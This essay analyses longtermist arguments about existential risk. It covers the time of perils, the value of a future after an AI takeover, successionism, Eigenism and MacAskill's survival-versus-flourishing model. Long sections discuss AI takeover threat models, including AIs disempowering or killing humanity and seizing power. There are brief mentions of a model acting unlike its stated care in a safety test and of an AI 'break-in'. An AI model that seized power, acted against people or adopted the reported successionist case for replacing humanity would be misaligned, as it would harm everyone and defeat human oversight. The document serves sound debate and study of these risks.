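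Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that it applies to the dangers pessimists fear most. Rogue AI and engineered pandemics come mainly from new technology, and consuming less wouldn't remove them. Safety research can create dangers of its own, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay.

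Settling other planets would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord put the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over a century, compared with 1 in 6 for all causes combined. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take over Earth. A civilisation spread over many light years might have years of warning, but he thinks humanity is many millennia away from spreading that far. One commenter replied that humanity may face the danger from superintelligence only once. On this view, if the first such system doesn't destroy humanity, it will be able to stop later ones, and colonies could then protect against much of the remaining risk. Another commenter worried that it might be easier to send weapons between stars than to maintain trust over such distances.

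AI longtermists probably expect safety mainly because of aligned superintelligence. Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, that cheap detection and sterilisation would stop pandemics, and that AI police could enforce treaties against wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Thorstad sets AI aside in a footnote because the question is too large for his paper. His doubts about wisdom, growth and space therefore don't refute the main argument of AI longtermists, but they leave AI longtermists with more to defend, namely that AI is the greatest danger of this century and will then protect against nearly every danger after it.

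That protection would have to be extremely reliable. As one commenter pointed out, the systems would need to keep good values for millions of years and get along with AIs in distant colonies that may have different ones. The systems could also be stable without good values, since any that can enforce a peace treaty for a billion years can enforce a dictator's orders for just as long. That world would count as a success in the models here, because they consider only extinction.

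### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* applies similar reasoning to published estimates. The mistakes are confusing the risk over all of history with the risk in one period, ignoring other dangers, and assuming that people will fill the space available to them.

Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. Thorstad points out that to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of no more than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this one. Even this small reduction would therefore require great care from future generations, whom nobody alive today can control. But if the risk will soon become negligible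 anyway, preventing a catastrophe now reduces the cumulative risk by almost as much as it reduces this century's, and Bostrom's shortcut is roughly right.

Ignoring background risk means valuing the removal of one danger as if no others existed. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century and counts only the reduction in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1%, it is $1,800 to $5,000. Both ranges exceed the figure of about $100 that he uses for the best global health charities.

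The same correction applies to AI. If Ord's total risk of one in six recurred every century, eliminating his 10% risk from AI for this century would be worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 of a century. Humanity would still face pandemics, and would face the risk from AI again in the next century. Aligned superintelligence might change this by removing the other dangers too. A longtermist who expects that should say so, because the benefit then comes from what the AI does afterwards as well as from avoiding the catastrophe.

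Population dynamics may matter most. Longtermist estimates usually multiply the number of people a place can support by the time it stays habitable, but people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could feed. The global average has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to around 2.3. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁴, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety falls from 100 lives per $100 to 0.03, slightly above the 0.025 for bednets.

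Groups with large families might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children don't reliably adopt their parents' views on family size. His evidence is a good reason not to assume a full planet, but projecting today's birth rates across centuries that may include superintelligence is also speculative.

The problem remains even if people settle space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending $1 million on humanity's survival with spending it on global health. He assumed that people would start settling the galaxy within a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that the survival spending does more good if extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad assumes that each colony grows for a thousand years before it sends out another, which makes expansion much slower and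 lowers the threshold to about 0.145%.

### How likely must the time of perils be?

A longtermist can think the time of perils is unlikely and still give it most of the weight in the calculation. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell makes this reply to Thorstad, arguing that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to a one-century time of perils followed by a risk of 0.01%, and 99% to a constant risk of 20%. A 10% cut is then worth

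0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 2.1 centuries,

or 21 times the Simple Model's answer. The time of perils contributes more than the constant-risk scenario at any probability above about 1 in 2,000. If the later risk were one in ten million, a probability of 1% would make the cut worth 2,000 centuries. In the 2022 discussion, Thorstad agreed that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis could often produce astronomical values.

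Uncertainty about the risk doesn't have this effect by itself. If the risk never changes, a 10% cut is worth only a tenth of a century, whether that risk is 0.01% or 20%. The future may well be longer than an average risk suggests, because a civilisation that survives for eighty centuries was probably safer all along than people had guessed. But the larger value requires a single world that is dangerous now and safe later. One commenter warned against "borrowing" the large reduction in risk from a permanently dangerous world and the long future from a permanently safe one.

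Thorstad answered Yetter-Chappell in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He thinks 1% needs an argument, because the hypothesis combines several bold claims: that the risk is now 10% to 20%, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. He says anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yetter-Chappell replied that he was using 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils.

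Yetter-Chappell has the stronger argument here. People want to survive and will try to make the world safer, whereas nobody is working towards endless carols. Pessimists already accept that the risk is high now, so their only doubts are whether it will fall and whether it will stay low. But Thorstad is right to ask for evidence that it will stay low. Thorstad notes that the probability has to be assigned to the right version of the hypothesis, the one in which the fall is permanent. If the risk dropped to 0.01% but returned to 20% for one century in every ten, survivors of this century could expect only about 50 centuries, and the 10% cut would be worth one century instead of 200. New weapons or reckless leaders could cause such relapses, and a moderate improvement in institutions wouldn't rule them out.

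His other answer is that longtermists can't repeat the same argument indefinitely. They may need to assign separate small probabilities to the time of perils, to a huge population, and to the moral and decision theories under which people should act on such numbers. Each can take several zeros off the value of the work, which he calls "shedding zeroes". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks more than enough value would remain, because even a 0.01% chance of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives leaves 10⁴⁸ in expectation.

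The longtermist case for AI safety can withstand more doubt when the estimate of future lives is larger. AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, so two doubts that each reduce its value by a factor of 100 would erase the advantage. On their main estimate of 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and digital minds, the advantage is about 4 × 10¹³ and could survive six such doubts. Thorstad suggests that digital populations designed to value expansion are far more likely than humans to fill the available space, so a longtermist who relies on the largest estimates may be counting mostly nonhuman lives.

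## Would an AI takeover destroy everything of value?

If most future minds may be digital even when things go well, it isn't obvious what an AI takeover would destroy. Two longtermists can agree that the chance of a takeover is 35%, which is roughly Shlegeris's estimate, and still disagree enormously about the loss. Let p be the chance of a takeover, and let a be the expected value of a future run by AIs, as a fraction of the expected value of one run by humans. The expected loss, as a share of the human-run future, is then

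p × (1 − a).

People who state their p(doom) seldom state their a, the value of the future after an AI takeover as a fraction of its value without one. If the probability of takeover, p, is 35%, someone who sets a at 0 expects to lose 35% of the future's value. The expected loss is 17.5% if a is 0.5, and 3.5% if a is 0.9. If a is above 1, a takeover would make the future better.

### MacAskill's two figures

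In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill wrote that "AI safety is about who we want to guide the future", and that whether there will be a long-term future at all is a separate matter. He expects that in essentially every case where AI disempowers humanity, the AI will spread into space, and that in most of those cases the human species will survive too. He also thinks that even if a pandemic killed everyone, another technological species would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable.

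He therefore estimates a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. He says the second figure would be lower if the change had to be predictable, but not by enough to alter the comparison.

These figures don't conflict with the much higher estimates of takeover in surveys, because MacAskill counts a takeover as a change in who runs the future. The hope that intelligence would evolve again is shakier, because Earth has produced one technological species in about four billion years and has perhaps one billion habitable years left. A reader also asked whether the 1% allowed for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. If mirror life wrecked the whole biosphere, intelligence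 would be less likely to evolve again.

Another reader, Tristan Katz, asked whether "most worlds" meant the most likely ones, because Katz found the arguments for extinction after disempowerment compelling. MacAskill answered that if humans are disempowered, he thinks the chance that the species lasts beyond 2100 is more than 50%, and maybe 80% or more.

### Why sparing people might cost almost nothing

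MacAskill's main reason for thinking people might survive an AI takeover is that keeping them alive would take few resources. He estimates that sustaining all of present civilisation takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. Energy figures give a similar fraction, since humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, twenty trillion times as much. A small surviving population would need far less. An AI that wants power doesn't have to kill everyone to get it, so people could survive if even a few AIs had a very weak reason to keep them around. Those AIs might feel some nostalgia, want to run experiments on humans, or want to keep a promise to people who helped them.

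Paul Christiano had made much the same case in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares argued that an AI with no interest in people would kill them because it could burn the biosphere for a head start and would block or dismantle the Sun. It also would not want to leave behind a species able to build a rival superintelligence. Christiano replied that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on showing respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist, as well as on many other things.

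Even so, Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Expanding a few days sooner is worth little to AI systems as a group, but it could decide a war between two of them. A weak AI might also find that mass killing was its safest way to win.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts numbers on these possibilities and explains Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. About 15 points come from industrial expansion, which would make Earth uninhabitable unless the AIs took some trouble to keep people alive. Roughly five come from the fighting and its aftermath, and another four from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Greenblatt thinks the AIs will probably have at least a slight motive to spare humans (85%), and that a slight motive would fail about a fifth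 of the time, for instance because the AIs are impatient or locked in an industrial race. That leaves

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7,

a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient. It might still leave people living in a shelter while the oceans boil.

There is also a general reason to doubt literal extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and conditions, so an argument for extinction has to show not only that AI could cause an unprecedented disaster, but also why none of them could survive or adapt.

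### The case that AIs would not bother

Yudkowsky accepts that sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but he doesn't think this makes it likely to happen. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares asking a superintelligence to let that much through to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. The analogy works against the view that a superintelligence would spare Earth merely because doing so takes so little. But MacAskill and Christiano claim that some motive will probably exist, and billionaires do give away more than a billionth of their money when they care about something.

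So the dispute is about whether AIs would care at all. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky says that making an AI care slightly is as hard as making it care completely, just as someone would have to write all of Windows 11 to make an operating system that is Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time.

He and Soares develop the point in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who value nature would still get rid of agonising parasites if they could, and an AI that valued humans might want to edit humans too. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone's death, or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes, but they think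 very few of the ways an AI could care a little about humans lead to anything humans would like. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely".

Soares and Greenblatt disagree partly about what counts as survival. Soares doesn't count it as survival if the AI keeps an optimised imitation of humanity. But Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI rewires them against their will, so the definition explains only some of the disagreement. A bigger difference is Greenblatt's 85% estimate that AIs would care at least a little. A sceptical reader of Redwood Research's notes put this at no more than 10–15%, arguing that alignment good enough to produce the right kind of care would probably have prevented the takeover. If 15% replaces 85% in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that a small motive saves people falls from 70% to 12%.

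Today's models have learned from human writing and from training to talk as if they care about people. That is some evidence for Greenblatt's side, though Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AI Security Institute's test suggests that such talk can be a poor guide to how a model will act. It's hard to justify great confidence either way. Greenblatt's figure of 50% deaths is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast that half of humanity will die. Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, finds death rates below 5% or above 95% more plausible than anything in between.

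### How much depends on the survivors

Someone who holds a person-affecting view will think that whether humanity survives a takeover is nearly all that matters, since eight billion lives depend on it. It matters very little on the total view, because eight billion is less than a hundred-trillionth of the 10²⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. Greenblatt accordingly thinks that moving the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% shouldn't change what most people in the field do. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said that whether humanity ends up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or extinct matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

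One commenter there objected that most people care much more about whether their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. If the prediction of death is doubtful, the commenter argued, using it to recruit them is misleading, as it would be for climate activists to say that missing an emissions target will kill everyone. Soares answered that he does expect everyone to die, in the ordinary sense, and doesn't need to mention every exotic exception. That means he isn't saying something he disbelieves, but it adds no support for the prediction, and people who care mainly about their families have good reason to ask how well supported it is.

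### A universe with nobody in it

Yudkowsky and Soares think a is close to zero, but not because they care only about humans. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they care about minds of every kind, including minds on computer chips with values nothing like theirs. They even think humanity should build superintelligence one day, but they object to what they expect from one built in a hurry.

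They don't think a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious. Even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds, because creating them is rarely the most efficient way to achieve some other goal. And since most possible minds don't value variety, the first one to gain control would probably prevent other civilisations from arising or destroy those it met. They expect the galaxies it reshaped to be "empty and lifeless places". Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns the biosphere and then covers galaxy after galaxy with intricate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. The puppets satisfy some drive left over from training, and no two of them speak alike.

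On this account, an AI-run future would therefore not be valuable just because it contained complexity and intelligence. The account's weak point is its assumption that an AI's goals will be nearly arbitrary from a human point of view. If training on human language and human approval leaves an AI with recognisable goals, even distorted ones, the future might still contain something of value.

### Digital minds that could live very well

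The best-known case for valuing such a future begins with how good digital lives could be. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use "super-beneficiary" to mean a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They see many ways to create one. Software can be copied quickly, so digital minds could soon outnumber people. They could also think thousands of times faster than people and may need far fewer resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

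Their pleasures might also be more intense. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, an imbalance that an engineered mind needn't have.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that many moral views would regard never creating super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe. They add that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that we should give them everything and "let humanity perish" if humans are no longer useful. They recommend a compromise instead, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as owning everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The deal would be hard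 to maintain, however, when super-beneficiaries could outvote and outthink humans.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper conflates two possibilities. One is that an individual mind might be a "super-beneficiary", gaining more from a resource than any human could. The other is that a very large number of ordinary minds might together matter more than humanity. The second doesn't require super-beneficiaries and is much less strange, since a billion people already have a stronger combined claim than a thousand.

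Neither claim does much to show that a takeover would be good. Somebody has to want digital minds to be happy, and an AI pursuing an unrelated goal might create them only as workers. Shulman and Bostrom describe how economic pressure could lead to the constant deletion of "obsolete" minds and their replacement by newer ones. If those workers suffered, a could be negative, and the takeover would then be worse than an empty universe. But if Shulman and Bostrom are right about consciousness, their paper does establish that a future run by AI wouldn't necessarily be worthless.

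### One human ruler or an AI ruler

The comparison also depends on which human-run future we have in mind. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares AI takeover with a single human or small group using AI to take over the world. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

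He first compares the characters of humans and AIs. He argues that evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AIs for appearing kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than anyone can watch a person. He described the models at the time as "really nice and ethical". He also thinks an AI is less likely to be sadistic or vengeful than a human who seizes power.

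But the relevant AI is one that takes over, and a takeover shows that its developers' methods failed. Davidson also admits that AI values are much harder to predict than human ones. This wider spread could make the AIs that seize power worse than the humans who do, even if AIs are better on average. As a made-up example, suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI values follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and only agents below −2 would seize power. The humans who seize power would then average about −2.4, and the AIs about −3.6.

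Davidson draws a graph with this shape and then questions it. He thinks whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects the law and other people's authority, so developers might fail to make an AI obedient but still give it decent aims. He also doubts that AIs would want anything truly alien, since they learn the same broad concepts as people. This is his main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares.

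The best reason to doubt Davidson's conclusion, which his own note gives, is that future models will probably get much more of their training from automated tasks that reward success. Drives suited to those tasks, such as finishing on time and wasting nothing, would be a poor basis for a civilisation. The Hugging Face break-in looks more like the result of such drives than of kindness. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant recalled that most people who had considered the question earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Davidson also compares AI takeover with rule by one self-selected person, so someone can accept his conclusion and still much prefer a democracy to either.

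### Would anyone choose replacement?

Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, has some prominent adherents. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed everyone. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

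In the September 2026 essay *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks divides successionists into two groups. Accelerationists want more intelligence and complexity in the universe, and often think humans should accept losing an evolutionary contest. Utilitarians want more wellbeing. Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous because their view sounds kind and they have more influence at AI companies. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks about 5% of AI professionals would embrace human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% are comfortable with it because AI will be morally superior. These figures are Critch's impressions of AI professionals in general, most of whom are not longtermists.

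Hendrycks sees the same attitude in the way Bostrom's former Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk" from "hx-risk". An x-risk threatens all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AIs, while an hx-risk threatens humans. If humanity died out and blissful AIs inherited the cosmos, that would be a disaster only in the second sense. Many longtermists do count AIs among humanity's heirs. For a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Discussion Thread: Existential Choices Debate Week* defined "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the expected value probably lies in worlds with flourishing digital minds. But a takeover that left a universe of puppet shows would still be an x-risk by Bostrom's definition.

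Hendrycks argues that utilitarians could endanger humanity without wanting it to go extinct. If the public voted to keep AIs under human control, utilitarians at an AI company might conclude that this would deprive trillions of digital minds of happiness. They might then release AIs that share their values, accepting some danger to humanity. He mentions Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly. Hendrycks wants the government to treat utilitarian influence at AI companies as an insider threat.

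### The replies to Hendrycks

People in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* thought the essay gave the wrong impression of their movement. One wrote that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively". A utilitarian can also want humans to stay in charge, because AIs may have no wellbeing, may suffer, or may not build a flourishing world.

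Another commenter argued that even a committed successionist has to solve alignment first. A misaligned superintelligence will pursue whatever goals it has, and there is no reason to expect those to include anyone's bliss. Somebody answered that an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might do so even if it were misaligned in every other way. That is possible, but it's a narrow exception, and a utilitarian who rushed ahead would be risking humanity on that exception.

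These replies deal well with the idea that longtermists are indifferent to extinction, but they address the trade-off less well. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of takeover from 35% to 15%. Someone who sets a at 0 thinks it would save 20% of the future's value, and someone who sets a at 0.9 thinks it would save 2%. The second person would give up only a tenth as much for the policy, even if they don't want anyone to die. Hendrycks is right that this could affect decisions inside a company, but his evidence that it does is thin, and includes details of who lived together and who married.

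His proposed alternative is a moral theory he calls Eigenism. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, has each person or AI maximise

S = sum of c(i) × w(i).

w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i, and c(i) is how much of the agent's identity (its memories, values and relationships) that individual carries. When many individuals carry the same piece of that identity, each gets only part of the credit for it. Utilitarians in effect give everyone the same c, while egoists give themselves 1 and everyone else 0. Hendrycks gives example weights for a typical person.

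| Who | How many | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Only child | 1 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Close companion AI, if sentient | 1 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Parent | 2 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| Family dog | 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Stranger from the same culture | 300 million | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0022 |
| Foreign stranger | 7.8 billion | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0049 |

A commenter in the forum thread noticed the dog's weight, which is over three-quarters of that of all foreign strangers combined. If the dog and each stranger had as much wellbeing to lose, the formula would favour the dog over six billion of them. The companion AI has 14 times the weight of all foreign strangers combined, even though the theory is meant to stop people from putting AIs first. Hendrycks says the figures are only illustrative and that shared race gives negligible reason for concern. His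 further point, that people have separate and stronger reasons not to harm strangers because everyone benefits from norms against cruelty, softens the result but doesn't change the weights.

Eigenism does block one route to replacement. If a community adds M barely happy newcomers to its N members, and they share only a generic part g of its identity, the community's total changes by about

M/(N + M) × g × (newcomers' wellbeing − members' wellbeing).

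However large M becomes, the newcomers can't outweigh everyone else by numbers alone, and the change is negative because they are less happy than the members. But the AIs in *Suicidal Compassion* are blissful. If g is 1% and each newcomer is a thousand times as happy as a person, the change is positive and about ten times the community's whole previous total. Hendrycks would probably answer that alien AIs share far less than 1%. An optional version of the theory also gives irreplaceable people extra protection. Without a much smaller share or that protection, intense enough bliss still makes the change positive.

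Accepting the theory would also weaken the case for longtermism. Hendrycks holds that connectedness fades with every generation, so people a million years from now would be "moral strangers" to whom people today owe little. Someone who accepts that has a reason to keep AI from replacing humanity this century, but much less reason to prioritize the far future.

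## Should survival or the quality of the future come first?

MacAskill thinks an event this century is much more likely to change how good the long-term future is than to prevent that future from existing. A longtermist who agrees still has to choose between making civilisation more likely to survive and making its future better if it does. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that the two deserve roughly equal priority, and that improving the future might deserve more.

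### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill's model has two parts. Surviving, S, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or through permanent disempowerment. Flourishing, F, is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids such a loss, as a fraction of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means a future that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, at about the 99.99th percentile. The expected value of the future is then

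S × F.

In his main example, which is close to his own view, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Ending all risk to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

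Other inputs reverse the ranking. If S is 50% and F is 60%, the future is worth 30%. Ending the risk then adds 30 points and perfecting the quality adds only 20. In general, the gain from perfect quality divided by the gain from certain survival is

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S),

which is above 1 whenever S is larger than F.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival (points) | Gain from perfect quality (points) | Quality gain ÷ survival gain |
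|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 60% | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.47 |

The last row roughly represents someone who shares Yudkowsky's p(doom) but accepts MacAskill's estimate of the future's quality. That person should still put survival first, so some of the disagreement about priorities is disagreement about risk.

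The main example may understate the case for quality. MacAskill cites an argument by Trammell that a world in need of rescue is probably badly coordinated or fragile, and so likely to have a worse future than average. If rescued worlds were worth 5% instead of 10%, ending the risk would gain 1 point, and achieving perfect quality would gain 72 times as much.

### Why a great future might be a narrow target

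The argument depends mostly on the 10% figure, which seems strangely low for a future without a catastrophe. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a figure of about that size in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, where Moorhouse is a researcher. They begin by noting that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, brutal punishments or the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims didn't see these as wrong.

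Many moral views imply that something similar is true now. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and people who care about animals point to the tens of billions living in misery on farms. They can't all be right about everything, but if any one view is right, most people are overlooking or tolerating something terrible.

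Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. It could still go badly wrong without its inhabitants noticing, and often no choice would be safe on every reasonable view. People might own digital minds as they own software today, and give those minds far worse lives than they could have had. If people gave digital minds the vote instead, the minds could multiply until they ran everything, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter. People might also fill the galaxy with machines in a state of bliss when what counts is friendship and achievement, or make the opposite mistake.

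One flaw can do this much damage if value works like a product. Suppose five things matter, each scores between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the five scores multiplied together. A future with four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has an average score of 0.74 but a value of only 0.07. If every score is random and independent, the expected value is

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03,

while a future at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48. The average future is then about 7% as good as one of the best, which happens to fall within MacAskill's range.

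But that result depends on using five factors and assuming that they are independent. With two factors, the average future would be worth about a quarter of the best. If a single cause, such as how wisely people make decisions, gave all five factors the same score, the average future would be worth about a sixth of the best. The model shows how a mostly good future could have little of the value it might have had, but it doesn't establish that the real figure is 10%.

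Scale also matters on views like the total view, where value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views like this "fussy", because few futures come close to the best. They call a view "easygoing" if many futures do.

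### Would people aim for it?

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most future people would aim at the best outcomes in this way.

People already agree that health and wealth are valuable, but these help with almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of both, someone who cares about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences will want to create very different lives. Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president announced a revelation while the US government was pressing it to stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views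 may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress is limited comfort too. Oppressed groups often won better treatment by protesting and organising, but chickens can't do that, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers might help if people wanted their advice, but today's politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. If there are objective moral truths, they might strike most people as alien, and people could learn them without acting on them, or avoid learning them at all. If there are no such truths, there is no single set of values that everyone would reach through reflection. Even two utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible could disagree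 about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. Without objective moral truths, then, F has no single value, and each person has to estimate it by their own standards.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants to fill the universe with happy minds. The majority can keep this galaxy and give the others to the utilitarians, and both groups get nearly everything they want. Such a trade requires some people to have the right values and enough power to bargain. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats and extortion could cancel or reverse the gains, as when one group threatens to create something another finds abhorrent.

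These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%. If the chance of survival is 80%, that revision alone cuts the advantage of quality over survival from about 400 times to between 36 and 76 times.

### Is a merely good future good enough?

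Many people would call the common-sense utopia a near-best future. They'd say that a good future is easy to reach once humanity survives, so F might be 90%, and survival would come first if S is below 90%.

MacAskill has some sympathy for this view. The essays define a future's value through gambles, so a future has a value of 10% if getting it for certain is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, he considered a choice between a certain utopia within the solar system and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. If value is proportional to size, the gamble is twice as good, but he thought it would be "problematic" to take it.

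The obvious way to avoid the gamble is to put an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point more happy people add almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with a limit are still fussy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which is enormous and may already contain a great deal of value, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it. If good and bad things have separate limits, using as little as one part in 10²² of all resources for something bad can keep the future from being even half as good as it could be. They find only a small class of easygoing views and consider those implausible for other reasons.

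This is a good argument against expecting an easygoing theory to be true. It is less persuasive to someone who trusts their judgement about the gamble more than any of the theories, and MacAskill says he has no positive view that he is excited about. Lukas Gloor, another participant, gave a simpler reason to refuse the gamble: the smaller utopia gives people alive now a future for themselves and their families. Someone who agrees can accept that larger futures contain more value and still not want to risk the smaller one.

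A low score can also make a future sound worse than it would be. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse pointed out that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be far better than today's world, and that the joy in it would be real.

### Can anyone improve it?

MacAskill thinks the best objection to his position is low tractability, meaning that there may be little anyone can do to improve the far future. This is why he says only that quality and survival are "in the same ballpark". In his example, work on quality could be very inefficient and still add as much value as work on survival. Removing a hundredth of the risk to survival would add 0.02 points to the value of the future, and so would raising F from 10% to 10.025%. But nobody could detect a change of that size in the quality of the far future, and there is no agreed way to cause one.

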